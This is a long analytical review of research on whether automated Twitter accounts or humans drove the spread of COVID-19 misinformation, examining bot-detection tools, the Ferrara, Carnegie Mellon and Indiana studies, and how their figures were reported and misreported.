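# Social bots and humans in the spread of COVID-19 misinformation on Twitter

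## Twitter, retweets and automated accounts in the pandemic

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or mostly by software. When COVID-19 spread around the world in early 2020, false claims about the disease spread online, and researchers began asking how much of this bots were responsible for. Most of them studied Twitter, which was renamed X in 2023. Over the next two years or so, they compared accounts that seemed automated with accounts that seemed human, looking at who retweeted whom, how fast, and what they shared. They reached different conclusions, partly because the evidence is hard to interpret and partly because they were often asking different questions.

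In 2020 a tweet was a message of up to 280 characters, usually public, that could include a link, a picture or a video. *What Types of COVID-19 Conspiracies Are Populated by Twitter Bots?* (Ferrara, 2020) distinguishes four ways of posting. An original tweet is written from scratch. A reply answers another tweet, and a quote embeds another tweet and adds a comment. A retweet shares someone else's tweet, unchanged, with the user's own followers.

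Most of the research relies on retweets. A retweet usually just passes on the original tweet, whereas a reply or quote may mock it. Retweeting takes one click and is also the easiest action to automate, requiring, as Ferrara remarks, one line of code. Researchers use retweets to draw a retweet network, in which each account is a point and each retweet is a link from the retweeting account to the one it retweets. An account's indegree is the number of links pointing to it, which roughly measures how much others retweet it. Twitter also marked some accounts as verified, mostly those of public figures and institutions, which at the time meant that it had confirmed the owner's identity.

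Researchers chose Twitter largely because they could get its data. Its application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs read and post tweets, was open, while Facebook's was far more limited. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) reported that virtually all studies of bot activity had used Twitter for this reason. The openness also attracted bots, because Twitter encouraged developers to build automated accounts. Twitter was therefore unusually hospitable to bots, and findings from it may not apply to Facebook or WhatsApp. The data were also incomplete. Twitter objected to outside research on the ground that the API did not reflect what users saw. The API also returned only tweets that were still public when a researcher requested them, so Himelein-Wachowiak, Giorgi and colleagues (2021), in *Bots and Misinformation Spread on Social Media*, could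 not retrieve tweets that users had since deleted or made private.

### The infodemic

Many writers called the flood of pandemic claims an "infodemic". The World Health Organization (WHO) defined the word in its *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* of 2 February 2020 as an "over-abundance of information – some accurate and some not", which made it hard for people to find guidance they could trust. Two weeks later the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the Munich Security Conference that "we're fighting an infodemic" and immediately turned to fake news, which he said spread faster than the virus. The WHO's current page, *Infodemic*, still defines the term broadly, as too much information during an outbreak, including false or misleading information. A study of bots in the infodemic can therefore be about bots that post accurate case counts.

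Himelein-Wachowiak and colleagues use "misinformation" for false or misleading information, regardless of any intent to deceive. Kbaier, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media*, reserve "disinformation" for falsehoods that people share knowingly and to cause harm. "Misinformation" suits research on bots better because tweet data contain no record of what an account's owner believed.

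One of the best-known false claims was that 5G mobile networks caused COVID-19 or helped it spread. *COVID-19 and the 5G Conspiracy Theory* (Ahmed et al., 2020) cites earlier research that traced the claim to a Belgian doctor's comments in January 2020. By early April, the hashtag #5GCoronavirus was trending in the United Kingdom and people were setting fire to phone masts, including one at a Birmingham hospital. Vandals damaged at least 20 masts between 2 and 6 April. The WHO (2020) replied that viruses cannot travel on radio waves or mobile networks, and that COVID-19 was spreading in many countries that had no 5G.

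Another claim was that the pandemic was a cover for a plan by Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, to implant trackable microchips in people. According to the BBC's *Vaccine rumours debunked*, it took hold in March 2020, after Gates said in an interview that there would eventually be "digital certificates" showing who had recovered, been tested or received a vaccine. He did not mention microchips, but they appeared in the headline of a widely shared article. In a YouGov poll in May 2020, 28% of Americans said they believed the story.

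Misinformation about cures also spread, and the WHO had to warn people that drinking methanol, ethanol or bleach would not cure COVID-19 and could kill them. Claims about hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, are harder to classify. When Ferrara wrote in mid-April 2020, doctors still disagreed about whether it worked, and he used it to show how a rumour can become misinformation as the evidence comes in. Large trials later that year found that it did not help patients in hospital. A researcher who labels a tweet from March 2020 using what people knew in December will get a different answer from one who uses what people knew when it was posted.

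### Bots, trolls and coordinated accounts

Ferrara's definition of a social bot, an account predominantly or completely controlled by software, doesn't specify the account's purpose. Some bots are harmless and obvious, such as @big_ben_clock, which tweets the time every hour. Many news feeds also post headlines automatically, and during the pandemic they posted a steady stream of coronavirus updates. Spam accounts push advertisements or harmful links and use whatever topic is popular, so COVID-19 was bound to attract them. Covert political accounts pose as ordinary people. Gorwa and Guilbeault cite an early example from the 2010 special election in Massachusetts, when somebody used a small network of automated accounts to smear a candidate. A year later in Russia, bots clogged the hashtags that activists were using to discuss an election. Most people picture covert political accounts when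 they hear the word "bot", but studies that count bots usually include news feeds and spam accounts as well.

Many accounts are partly automated, and researchers call these cyborgs. Gorwa and Guilbeault find no agreement on how much automation separates a cyborg from a bot. For example, a media organisation such as the BBC may have accounts that tweet automatically with occasional human oversight, and they ask whether these are bots or cyborgs.

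Trolls, unlike bots, are people. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company based near St Petersburg, reportedly employed hundreds of bloggers to post under invented identities. Journalists covering the 2016 American election used "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" interchangeably. Gorwa and Guilbeault would reserve "social bot" for automated accounts and call a fake account that a person runs by hand a sockpuppet.

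Coordination is also distinct from automation. Coordinated accounts act together to push a message, which paid bloggers can do without automation. The Big Ben account is fully automated but doesn't coordinate with any other account. Some accounts are both automated and coordinated. Himelein-Wachowiak and colleagues mention, for example, a network of roughly 13,000 bots that tweeted about Brexit and mostly disappeared soon after the vote. In the 2017 British general election, real supporters volunteered their own profiles for automated campaigning.

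It can be very hard to tell from the outside whether an account is automated or run by a person. Ahmed and colleagues found an account named 5gcoronavirus19 that sent 303 tweets in about a week, with no apparent purpose except to promote the 5G claim. The account was created in 2012, so its owner had probably renamed it. Either a script or one committed person with a phone could have sent those tweets.

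### How the studies worked

Most of the studies use a similar method, which an invented tweet can illustrate. On 3 April 2020, a man called Dan, who has 900 followers, tweets that 5G is making people ill, adds #5GCoronavirus, and links to an article on a fictional website, Open Eyes Daily. Over the next day, 50 accounts retweet him.

Researchers first collect tweets by searching Twitter's API for keywords. Ahmed and colleagues searched for "5Gcoronavirus", with or without the hash sign. Himelein-Wachowiak and colleagues used 15 terms, including #covid19 and #socialdistancing. A hashtag search collects tweets from people who use the hashtag to spread a claim, from those who retweet them, and from those who use it to ridicule the claim. It misses tweets that discuss the claim only in other words, such as "phone masts". In a sample of 233 tweets from their collection, Ahmed and colleagues found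 that 34.8% linked 5G to COVID-19, 32.2% denounced or ridiculed the idea, and the rest took no view.

Next the team runs each account through a detection tool, which in most of these studies is Botometer, from Indiana University. Botometer compares the account's profile, contacts, language and timing with those of accounts already labelled as bots or humans. It then returns a bot score, usually between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the account resembles known bots. The team chooses a threshold and counts accounts that score above it as bots. If ten of Dan's retweeters have disappeared by the time the team checks, and Botometer scores the other 40, the team might count eight of them as bots with a threshold of 0.5 but only two with a threshold of 0.8.

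A study could plausibly lose ten accounts out of 50. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026), which deals with cancer misinformation, still uses this design and obtained Botometer scores for only 66.9% of its 96,836 accounts. Of the full set, 14.2% were suspended and 13.3% no longer existed. If platforms suspend bots more readily than people, a late count will miss some of the bots. The study also repeated its comparison with the threshold set at each step from 2.5 to 4 on Botometer's 1-to-5 scale, because earlier teams had used values across that range. Ferrara set no threshold. He compared the tenth of accounts with the highest scores to the tenth with the lowest, which excludes the doubtful accounts in the middle, so his comparison doesn't cover them.

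Next, the team checks the website behind each link against a published list of unreliable outlets compiled by journalists, fact-checkers or academics. Open Eyes Daily is on the list, so the team counts Dan's tweet and all its retweets as links to a low-credibility source, the usual stand-in for misinformation, without having to read the article.

The team compares bots with humans only after that. In the retweet network, Dan has an indegree of 50, and eight of those links come from bots at the lower threshold. A bot was the first to retweet him, 20 seconds after he posted, and most of the people retweeted him hours later. To compare content, the team looks at what else the accounts were posting. For example, the bots might repeat one political hashtag while the people write about schools and shopping.

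These comparisons can mislead. Twitter's data tied each retweet to the original author, so a user who retweeted a tweet after seeing it only through a bot's retweet is linked on the map to the tweet's author, not the bot. The bot may also have retweeted first simply because software is quick.

### What a list of websites misses

Researchers label whole websites because there are too many tweets to read individually. Ferrara, for example, worked with 43.3 million English-language tweets. These labels apply to publishers, so they don't show whether a particular claim is false.

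A website list would have missed Dan's tweet if he had typed his theory without a link or posted a screenshot of the article. Some widely shared tweets also made false claims in their own text. The BBC's *Coronavirus* fact-check describes one that misquoted Bill Gates, stating that he "admits the vaccine will no doubt kill 700,000 people", and drew more than 45,000 retweets and likes. It linked to a video, but no single rating makes sense for a site like YouTube, which carries both lectures on virology and the theory that 5G kills. YouTube was the second most common web domain in the tweets that Ahmed and colleagues gathered.

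The Reuters Institute's *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation* gives some idea of how much misinformation might be missed by looking only for links to bad websites. It examined 225 items in English that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading between January and March 2020. About 88% had appeared on social media platforms, 8% in news outlets and 7% on other websites. In 24%, the falsehood was a wrong description of a picture or video. These proportions don't directly measure the share of tweets missed, because fact-checkers choose what to check and a social media post may itself link to a website. But they make it unlikely that links to bad websites were most of the problem.

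Relying on the list can also mean counting accurate posts as misinformation. If Open Eyes Daily reprints an accurate agency report on hospital admissions, everyone who shares it will count as spreading misinformation. So will a doctor who links to the 5G article to rebut it. Reputable publishers also sometimes print false claims. Kbaier and colleagues note that the *Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper tying the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. A link to that paper would count as reliable.

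These errors may affect bots and humans unequally, which could distort a comparison between them. An automated headline feed posts links all day, while people also joke, argue and share pictures. Counting links could then capture a larger share of bots' activity than of people's.

### Three questions

Debates about bots tend not to distinguish between how many accounts are bots, what share of the misinformation they post, and how much of its spread they cause. These figures can differ widely, as the example of Dan's retweeters shows. At a threshold of 0.5, eight of the 40 scored accounts, or 20%, count as bots. Suppose that the 40 accounts posted 200 links to listed websites that week, and that the eight bots posted 100, or half, of them. Suppose also that only two of the 32 human retweeters saw Dan's tweet because a bot had retweeted it. The other 30 would have retweeted him without the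 bots.

Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, estimated that between 9% and 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots, counting accounts regardless of topic. Himelein-Wachowiak and colleagues recount that, early in the pandemic, one study attributed 45% of tweets about COVID-19 to bots, and Twitter objected that the detection method was mistaking people for bots. Even if the 45% figure is right, it covers all tweets about the pandemic, including news bulletins, so it doesn't show how much of the misinformation came from bots.

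The amount of spread that bots cause is the hardest of these to measure, because it depends on what people would have seen and done without the bots, and tweet data include retweets but not who saw them. Amplification means making a message more widely seen than it would otherwise have been. A bot with no followers can retweet someone repeatedly without showing their tweets to anyone new. It might still help them reach more people, since retweets can raise a tweet in the platform's rankings, and Ferrara lists manipulating those rankings among the known aims of political bots.

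## The view that bots pushed COVID-19 conspiracy theories

On one reading of the evidence, people used automated accounts to push conspiracy theories about COVID-19 while most of Twitter discussed the disease itself. The best evidence comes from Ferrara, who found that accounts that looked automated promoted political conspiracies, while accounts that looked human mostly discussed public health. This claim concerns only what bots posted and is weaker than many headlines from the spring of 2020. It could be true even if bots posted only a small part of the misinformation and persuaded nobody.

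### Bots and trolls in the vaccine debate

Researchers had already found bots in arguments about vaccines. For *Weaponized Health Communication*, Broniatowski, Jamison and colleagues (2018) collected tweets from July 2014 to September 2017 and estimated how likely each user was to be a bot. They compared how often different kinds of account tweeted about vaccines, and how many of those tweets opposed vaccination. They also analysed the tweets under a hashtag linked to Russian trolls.

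The accounts that leaned against vaccines were "content polluters", which spread malware and unwanted advertising. According to *Effects of Pope Francis' Religious Authority and Media Coverage*, which summarises the study, these accounts posted anti-vaccine messages 75% more often than the average user. Russian trolls also tweeted about vaccines unusually often, but they argued for both sides about equally. Broniatowski and colleagues concluded that the trolls wanted to promote discord, and that they made a settled question look like an open debate. The researchers also warned that confronting vaccine sceptics directly could help bots create the same impression.

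This makes it plausible that bots would join in when a pandemic arrived. But trolls are people, so half of the precedent doesn't involve automation. The content polluters may have had no view on vaccines, since alarming claims also get people to click on links. Later reports often blur these distinctions. GW Today's *Russian Trolls, Bots Influence Vaccine Discussion on Twitter* (2018), published by the lead researchers' university, attributed the 75% to bot accounts in general, and Kbaier and colleagues wrote that bots communicated anti-vaccine messages. However, a systematic review, *Characteristics of Antivaccine Messages on Social Media*, cites a study in which 77% of the bots were pro-vaccine and mainly retweeted other pro-vaccine accounts.

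### Ferrara's study

Ferrara's team began collecting tweets about the virus on 21 January 2020, when the United States announced its first case. The study covers 43.3 million tweets up to 12 March, the day before the country declared a national emergency. The team obtained Botometer scores for a random sample of 1,056,124 accounts, about one in twelve in the data. Ferrara compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tenths of this sample, about 105,600 accounts each.

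| | Lowest-scoring tenth | Highest-scoring tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Bot score | Up to about 0.04 | About 0.44 and above |
| Tweets in the data | 756,940 | 671,774 |
| Retweets among them | 468,539 (62%) | 540,007 (80%) |
| Average account age in days | About 2,900 | About 1,200 to 1,600 |
| Suspended by 2 April 2020 | 2.1% to 2.3% | 2.1% to 2.2% |
| Verified | About 2% | About 0.1% |

The high-scoring accounts mostly passed on what others had written. Ferrara listed the ten most common three-word phrases in what each group wrote or passed on, then dropped any phrase that appeared on both lists. Some of the high-scoring group's remaining phrases came from news bots, such as "coronavirus live updates". Others were strings of political keywords, including Infowars, a hyperpartisan news site, and QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret "deep state" plot against Donald Trump. The QAnon slogan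 "Where We Go One We Go All" also appeared in abbreviated form. The hashtags were similar, with #qanon and #greatawakening characteristic of the high-scoring accounts.

The timing of the conspiracy phrases also looked suspicious. Phrases about Infowars peaked on 12 February, and the QAnon phrases followed within days, while news bots posted steadily throughout. Accounts with low bot scores were busiest in late January and early February, when the disease was reaching the United States, and again in early March, when it was killing people there. The conspiracy phrases peaked between these two periods, when those accounts were less active. Ferrara suggests that somebody may have coordinated the phrases, and compares them to "trend hijacking", in which bots attach their own message to a popular topic.

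He also read tweets from both groups. The most popular tweets in the high-scoring group came from accounts that had posted thousands of times about COVID-19 in a fixed format: a news item, a row of hashtags and a link, usually to a YouTube video. YouTube had already removed many of these. Other links went to sites such as Infowars and ZeroHedge, which claimed in headlines that the virus came from a Wuhan laboratory, that it was a "globalist biological weapon" or that the American military had brought it to China. One story, which spread in mid-February, tied the outbreak to the launch of 5G in Wuhan. The low-scoring accounts cited established news organisations and health agencies. They tweeted at first about events in China, and later about handwashing, quarantine, government measures and the economy.

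Random errors in the bot scores would tend to hide this contrast, which is the strongest argument for taking it seriously. If Botometer had sorted accounts more or less arbitrarily, the two groups would have contained similar mixtures of people and bots, and they should have posted about similar things. Instead, QAnon slogans were among the most common phrases in the high-scoring group, while public health advice was among those in the low-scoring group. The news bots are further evidence, because they show that Ferrara wasn't treating every automated account as a propagandist. To explain the result away, a sceptic has to suppose that Botometer made a particular kind of error, such as giving high scores to people who support QAnon and retweet all day.

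Ferrara's later work on American politics also suggests that bots gathered around conspiracy theories. In October 2020 he told Defense One (*Twitter Bots Promote Right-Wing Conspiracies, Paper Shows*, 2020) that bots made up about 5% of accounts in ordinary left- and right-leaning discussions but 10% to 15% of those associated with conspiracy groups. He said they accounted for up to 20% of the engagement with hyperpartisan news websites, which leaves at least 80% to other accounts.

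### Problems in the figures

Some of the supporting evidence in Ferrara's paper is weaker than he suggests. He reports a strong correlation between high bot scores and suspension by Twitter, which would suggest that the scores identified real abuse. But his table shows almost identical suspension rates for the accounts with the highest and lowest scores. The highest suspension rate, about 3.5%, was for accounts around the 75th percentile, with scores of only about 0.22. He also points out that about half of the suspended accounts scored above 0.1, but so did about half of all the accounts.

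The suspensions are weak evidence either way about the high-scoring accounts, because Twitter may have removed the most blatant bots before Ferrara's team could score them. Twitter had suspended 3.7% of accounts in the full dataset, more than in any row of the table.

The account ages are a bigger problem because Ferrara gives two incompatible sets of figures. In the text, high-scoring accounts were on average less than 100 days old when they first tweeted about COVID-19, and over 80,000 were between 50 and 100 days old. In the table, the average is about 1,600 days for one half of the group and 1,200 for the other. If 80,000 of the 105,600 accounts were under 100 days old, the rest would have to average about 15 years old to produce the table's figures, but Twitter had existed for only 14 years.

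This matters because we would expect a wave of new accounts if somebody had built them to exploit the pandemic. If the table is right, a typical high-scoring account dated from 2015 or 2016, too early to have been created with COVID-19 in mind. If the text is right, the high scores may be wrong, because detection tools are prone to mistaking new users for bots.

Ferrara's accepted manuscript also contains an arithmetic error. He checked how many of the accounts in his analysis of phrases were verified. In the high-scoring group, 9 of 1,803 were verified, which is 0.5%, but the manuscript gives 0.05%. In the low-scoring group, 215 of 1,037 were verified, or 20.7%. The manuscript therefore describes low-scoring accounts as 414 times more likely to be verified, when they were about 41 times more likely.

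A ratio of 41 is still very large, but it also reflects how unusual the "human" group was. One in five of the low-scoring accounts in this analysis was verified, and Ferrara says the group consisted mainly of established accounts that reported on public health. Accounts in the lowest tenth as a whole had been on Twitter for about eight years on average. Long-standing users, journalists and institutions don't represent Twitter users in general, and it isn't surprising that they tweeted more about handwashing than about QAnon. An ordinary person who believed in QAnon and had a bot score of 0.2 would be in neither group.

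The wording suggests that 1,803 is the number of high-scoring accounts that posted the phrases. If so, they made up less than 2% of the highest-scoring tenth. Ferrara's method picks out what is distinctive about a group, even if it is uncommon within that group. The comparison does not show that most bots promoted conspiracy theories, or what share of all conspiracy tweets came from bots.

Ferrara also writes that the accounts with the highest bot scores posted about 27 times more about COVID-19 than those with the lowest, but this is true only as a share of everything they had ever tweeted (0.81% against 0.03%). The low-scoring accounts were older and had tweeted far more overall. Multiplying the figures in the table gives roughly 13 tweets about COVID-19 for a typical high-scoring account and 5 for a typical low-scoring one. The lowest-scoring tenth of accounts posted more of the tweets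 in the data than the highest-scoring tenth.

The difference in retweeting is harder to dismiss, but it partly results from how researchers identify bots. Himelein-Wachowiak and colleagues list frequent retweeting among the patterns used to recognise them. An account that mostly retweets also depends on others to write the tweets, and the retweet figures don't show whether those others were bots or people such as Infowars presenters.

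The evidence about who ran the accounts is the weakest. One of Twitter's two data centres, which Ferrara associates with Asia, Russia and the Middle East, handled almost 50% more tweets from high-scoring accounts than from low-scoring ones. He speculates that state-run operations may explain some of this difference, but it could also arise if Botometer gave higher scores to ordinary users in those regions. The closely timed peaks hint at coordination, but people who follow the same websites also tend to post about the same thing in the same week.

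Still, most of these problems affect the supporting evidence, not the central observation that some high-scoring accounts posted QAnon and Infowars material in a repetitive format. The relevance of that observation to bots depends on whether the accounts were automated, and its importance for misinformation depends on how many there were.

### "Nearly half" of accounts

A much bigger claim, from Kathleen Carley, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, reached far more people. Her group has its own detection tool, Bot-hunter. The blog post *Bot Twitter Accounts Discussing COVID-19* (2020) quotes her seminar of 31 March 2020: "about 45% of the users are more than 50% likely to be bots". In April, Vice's *Nearly 50% of Twitter Accounts Talking about Coronavirus Might Be Bots* gave the figure as 45.5% of users. Carley told Vice that she had expected about 20%, based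 on earlier disasters and news events.

A tool like Bot-hunter gives each account a probability of being a bot. If these probabilities were accurate, nearly half of the accounts scored at 51% would be people. Counting every account above 50% as a bot therefore treats many uncertain cases as definite.

On 20 May Carnegie Mellon University publicised the research, which by then covered more than 200 million tweets. In a statement also published as *Many Twitter Accounts Spreading COVID-19 Falsehoods May Be Bots*, it said that misinformation campaigns using "convincing bots" were fuelling much of the discussion. Bots made up 82% of the 50 most influential retweeters and 62% of the top 1,000. Carley thought the activity around "reopening America", the campaign to end lockdowns, looked orchestrated, citing newly created accounts, bursts of simultaneous tweets and copied messages. She said it matched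 "the Russian and Chinese playbooks" but that proving who was behind it would take enormous resources.

The statement's figures for tweets about reopening America are hard to interpret. Accounts that are "possibly humans with bot assistants" produce 66% of the tweets, and accounts that are definitely bots produce 34%. These add up to 100%, which leaves no tweets from people without bot assistance. Presumably the percentages apply only to tweets from suspected bots, but the statement doesn't include this explanation.

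News organisations then gave several versions of the claim. NPR, in a story that Michigan Public (2020) carried, reported that nearly half of the accounts tweeting about the pandemic were likely bots, and then that such accounts had sent about 45% of the tweets, which is a different quantity. CNN's *Twitter accounts discussing 'reopening America' may be bots, research finds* applied the figure of one half to accounts arguing about lockdowns. The headline of CBS News' *Twitter Bots May Be Responsible For Half Of Reopening America Tweets* applied it to tweets in that argument, and the headline of The Independent's *Covid-19 conspiracy bots could be responsible for half of all virus tweets* applied it to all tweets about the virus. Simonton (2020), in *CMU researchers show most Twitter accounts tweeting about the coronavirus are bots*, changed the share of accounts from half to most.

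Hillary Clinton shared the NPR story with her 27.9 million followers. In June, Bloomberg's *We Can't Blame Covid-19 Misinformation on Bots* (2020) reported that about a dozen outlets had published the finding and that people had tweeted and retweeted their articles hundreds of thousands of times. It called the finding "not quite true".

Darius Kazemi, an independent researcher and artist who makes bots, was one of the first people to question the claim. According to The New York Times' *Who's a Bot?* (2020), he looked for the paper behind the headlines and found only a press release, with no data or code. He argued that a claim this surprising needed extremely good evidence. Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of site integrity, said that the company had seen nothing to support it. Twitter had an interest in saying so, but it also had account information that outside researchers lacked. Roth did not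 deny that spam was a problem, and said that Twitter had challenged millions of spammy accounts tweeting about COVID-19 since March.

Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, made a different objection. Bots can post any number of tweets that nobody reads, so researchers should measure what people see. His objection would apply even if the 45% figure were exactly right.

Carley told The New York Times that she was reluctant to release data before publication because another team had once taken her group's data and published first. She had shared early results because journalists and colleagues asked for them and she thought it was a public service. She also said that bots are not harmful in themselves, so a large share of bots does not necessarily indicate misinformation. In her data on the Black Lives Matter protests, where her group had reportedly classed 30% to 49% of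 accounts as bots, the bots overwhelmingly supported the protests and barely changed the overall balance of opinion. Many were retweeting news or messages from health authorities.

In a thread of tweets that began on 24 May, Kazemi (2020) praised Ferrara's paper as an example of how to do such research properly. It gave the search terms, the method and the tweets' identification numbers, so that others could check the work. Two days later he reported that Botometer was "not looking accurate" when he looked at high-scoring accounts himself. Many seemed to belong to people who used Twitter only occasionally, for example by pressing the "share" button on a news site. This was one person's informal review, but others had similar results with Botometer. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) describes a study of pandemic vaccine tweets in which only one of 68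 flagged accounts was automated.

### What Carnegie Mellon published

*Disinformation and Misinformation on Twitter during the Novel Coronavirus Outbreak* (Huang and Carley, 2020), a preprint dated 7 June, reported some of the research. It used 67 million tweets by 12 million users from 29 January to 4 March, which matches the collection Vice had described. It classed 28.6% of users as bot-like, down from the earlier 45.5%. The new figure covered only English speakers, and an account now needed a probability of 60% to count as a bot. Together, these changes lowered the figure by more than a third, though the paper doesn't show how much each contributed.

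Bot-like accounts' share of tweets was higher than their share of accounts. They posted about 44% of the tweets that Huang and Carley list for ordinary users, news agencies, government officials and reporters combined. So NPR's figure of 45% may have been roughly right for tweets, by this team's definition of a bot, even though it was much too high for accounts.

The paper also contains better evidence for the conspiracy view than the press statement did. Huang and Carley sorted news websites by reliability and searched for five false stories, then worked out how many of the tweets came from bot-like accounts. These are their results for "regular" users, meaning everyone except officials, journalists, companies and celebrities:

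| Tweets by regular users | Number | From bot-like accounts |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 6,516,340 | 42% |
| Link to a site that only fabricates stories | 2,090 | 71% |
| Link to a site with falsehoods and flawed editing | 45,200 | 67% |
| Link to a more doubtful case | 45,503 | 56% |
| Link to a trusted news site | 509,188 | 48% |
| Mention the virus as a bioweapon | 45,791 | 47% |
| Mention bleach as a cure | 5,826 | 43% |
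| Mention garlic as a cure | 2,316 | 41% |
| Mention sesame oil as a cure | 279 | 39% |
| Mention chlorine dioxide as a cure | 262 | 35% |

The less reliable the site, the more often a bot-like account posted the link. Bot-like accounts posted about 57,000 of the 93,000 links to sites in the three unreliable categories, or 61%. Unreliable sites made up about 19% of the news links from these accounts and 12% of those from other regular users. If the classifications are right, this difference is real, but bot-like accounts still linked to trusted news about four times as often as to unreliable sites.

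The pattern is much weaker for the false stories. Bot-like accounts were slightly more prominent in tweets about the bioweapon theory than in tweets generally, no more prominent in tweets about bleach, and less prominent in tweets about the other supposed cures. The keyword searches also caught jokes and corrections, and many of the tweets about bleach were jokes. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that bots were pushing every kind of false claim. Bot-like accounts stood out in links to certain websites and perhaps in one political conspiracy theory.

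Bot-hunter's "bot-like" label was also very broad, covering 33% of news agencies' accounts and 20% of government officials'. Huang and Carley suggest several explanations: some organisations automate their posts, an account shared by several people can look automated, and the tool makes mistakes. They nevertheless argue that somebody may have set up a group of bots to promote the least credible sites. Another Carnegie Mellon study, *Characterizing COVID-19 Misinformation Communities Using a Novel Twitter Dataset* (2020), also found that bots made up a larger share of misinformed users (19%) than of informed ones (11%), though the gap was smaller.

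### Where the 66% comes from

Another widely repeated figure is that up to 66% of bots were tweeting about COVID-19. Himelein-Wachowiak and colleagues took five lists of bots that other researchers had published between 2011 and 2019, and looked up the accounts that were still tweeting in 2020. They then counted how many of these accounts had used at least one of their pandemic keywords between 1 January and 21 August. The share ranged from 53% on one list to 66% (515 of 780 accounts) on another, and was about 57% across all five.

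The 66% is a share of accounts already on a list of bots, so it doesn't measure how many accounts in the pandemic discussion were bots, or how much of the misinformation bots posted. An account needed only one tweet with #covid19 to be counted, and the bots averaged 769 tweets each over nearly eight months. Most people who tweeted that much in 2020 would surely have mentioned the pandemic at some point. There was no human group for comparison, so the result doesn't show that bots were unusually likely to tweet about it.

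The accounts were also unusual for bots, since only about 13% of the roughly 29,500 accounts originally on the five lists were still active. These had escaped suspension for between one and nine years, perhaps because they were harmless or because some had never been bots. Himelein-Wachowiak and colleagues did not check whether anything the bots posted was false. They acknowledge that the bots may have mostly retweeted mainstream news, as another study of pandemic hashtags had found. They base their belief that bots probably helped to spread rumours on earlier research, including a finding that about a third of the top sharers of low-credibility content were likely bots.

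Some papers cite the number without these qualifications. In *Scope and Prospects of Social Media for Patient Education and Engagement*, a review for doctors, Kumar, Premaraja and colleagues (2026) state that bots "play a disproportionate role in amplifying misinformation". As evidence, they say that up to 66% of active bots were generating COVID-19 content and exploiting people's tendency to share emotional material. The original analysis did not measure amplification, misinformation or people's emotions. To show that the bots' role was disproportionate, Kumar and colleagues would need to compare the share of misinformation that came from bots with the share of accounts that were bots, and the 66% is neither.

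## The view that humans did most of the spreading

Several research teams concluded that people may have spread most of the misinformation. They found that accounts that looked human posted most of the links to low-credibility websites, and that a few politicians, campaigners and media outlets attracted a large share of the retweets. This conclusion is compatible with Ferrara's finding that bots favoured conspiracy theories.

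### Links to unreliable websites in March 2020

*Prevalence of Low-Credibility Information on Twitter During the COVID-19 Outbreak* (Yang, Torres-Lugo and Menczer, 2020) gave an early estimate. The three researchers worked at Indiana University, the home of Botometer, so they had no obvious reason to play down bots. From a random 10% sample of public tweets, they selected those posted between 9 and 29 March 2020 that used #coronavirus or #covid19 and linked to an outside website. They excluded links to other social media, which they could not easily check. They then looked for links to 570 low-credibility sources, a broad list that combined four earlier ones and included hyperpartisan and satirical sites.

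Links to these 570 websites appeared in 0.89% of the tweets, compared with 0.98% for the New York Times and less than 0.65% for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. About 68% of the tweets with low-credibility links were retweets, compared with 54% for the New York Times and for links in general.

To find bots, the team used BotometerLite, a simpler version of Botometer that needs only the profile information attached to each tweet, and set the threshold at 0.5. Accounts that were likely human posted most of the original tweets and most of the retweets with low-credibility links. Bots posted a larger share of these tweets than of tweets linking to other websites, but still a minority.

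This seems to contradict Huang and Carley, who attributed most links to unreliable sites to bot-like accounts. But their tool, Bot-hunter, flagged more than twice the proportion of users that BotometerLite did. A tool that labels more accounts as bots will also attribute more of the links to bots. The conclusion that people posted most of the links therefore depends partly on which tool is more accurate.

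### Counting accounts and counting tweets

An account that posts the same link many times can distort a count of tweets, so Yang and colleagues also counted each account once. The difference between low-credibility links and other links then almost disappeared:

| Accounts that shared a link to | Likely bots among them |
|---|---|
| A low-credibility source | 12.1% |
| Any outside website | 11.7% |
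| The CDC | 10.6% |
| The New York Times | 6.5% |

Of every 1,000 accounts that shared any link, 117 were likely bots and 883 were likely humans. Of every 1,000 that shared a low-credibility link, 121 were bots and 879 were humans. A bot was therefore only about 4% more likely than a human to have shared a low-credibility link. If 10% of the humans did so, about 10.4% of the bots did.

Bots were hardly more common among accounts sharing low-credibility sources than among accounts sharing links in general. They were almost twice as common among accounts sharing low-credibility sources as among those sharing New York Times articles, but most of this difference arises because few bots shared the newspaper's articles, which makes links in general a better baseline.

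Bots stood out more when the team counted tweets rather than accounts, which suggests that a few very active bots posted a lot of low-credibility links. Imagine two groups of 100 accounts, each with 12 bots and 88 people. In the first group, every account posts one link to ordinary news, so bots post 12% of the links. In the second, every account posts one low-credibility link, except for one bot that posts 40. Bots then post 51 of the group's 139 links, or 37%.

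Counting accounts is the better way to test whether bots in general leaned towards unreliable websites, and it suggests that they barely did. Tweet counts better measure how much of the material came from bots. In the example, people still post 63% of the low-credibility links.

Yang and colleagues also looked for coordinated accounts. Among accounts that had shared at least three links, they found 180 whose choice of low-credibility websites was very similar to that of at least one other account. Several posted suspiciously large volumes of partisan material, but accounts with high bot scores did not dominate the group. Some may have been run by people working together, and others by people who simply read the same websites.

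### Twitter and Facebook

Researchers at Indiana then compared Twitter with Facebook in *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (Yang, Pierri and colleagues, 2020). They collected 53 million English-language tweets about the pandemic, again from a 10% sample, and 37 million posts from public Facebook pages and groups. Both sets covered January to October 2020. About 900,000 of the tweets linked to one of 674 low-credibility websites, compared with 2.9 million that linked to one of 22 more credible ones.

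For each low-credibility website, the team counted the tweets from likely humans and from likely bots. A website with ten times as many bot tweets as another had about eleven times as many human tweets, so the two counts rose almost in proportion. The number of human tweets was roughly proportional to the number of bot tweets raised to the power of 1.04. If the most popular websites had owed their popularity to an unusually large proportion of bot tweets, this exponent would have been below 1.

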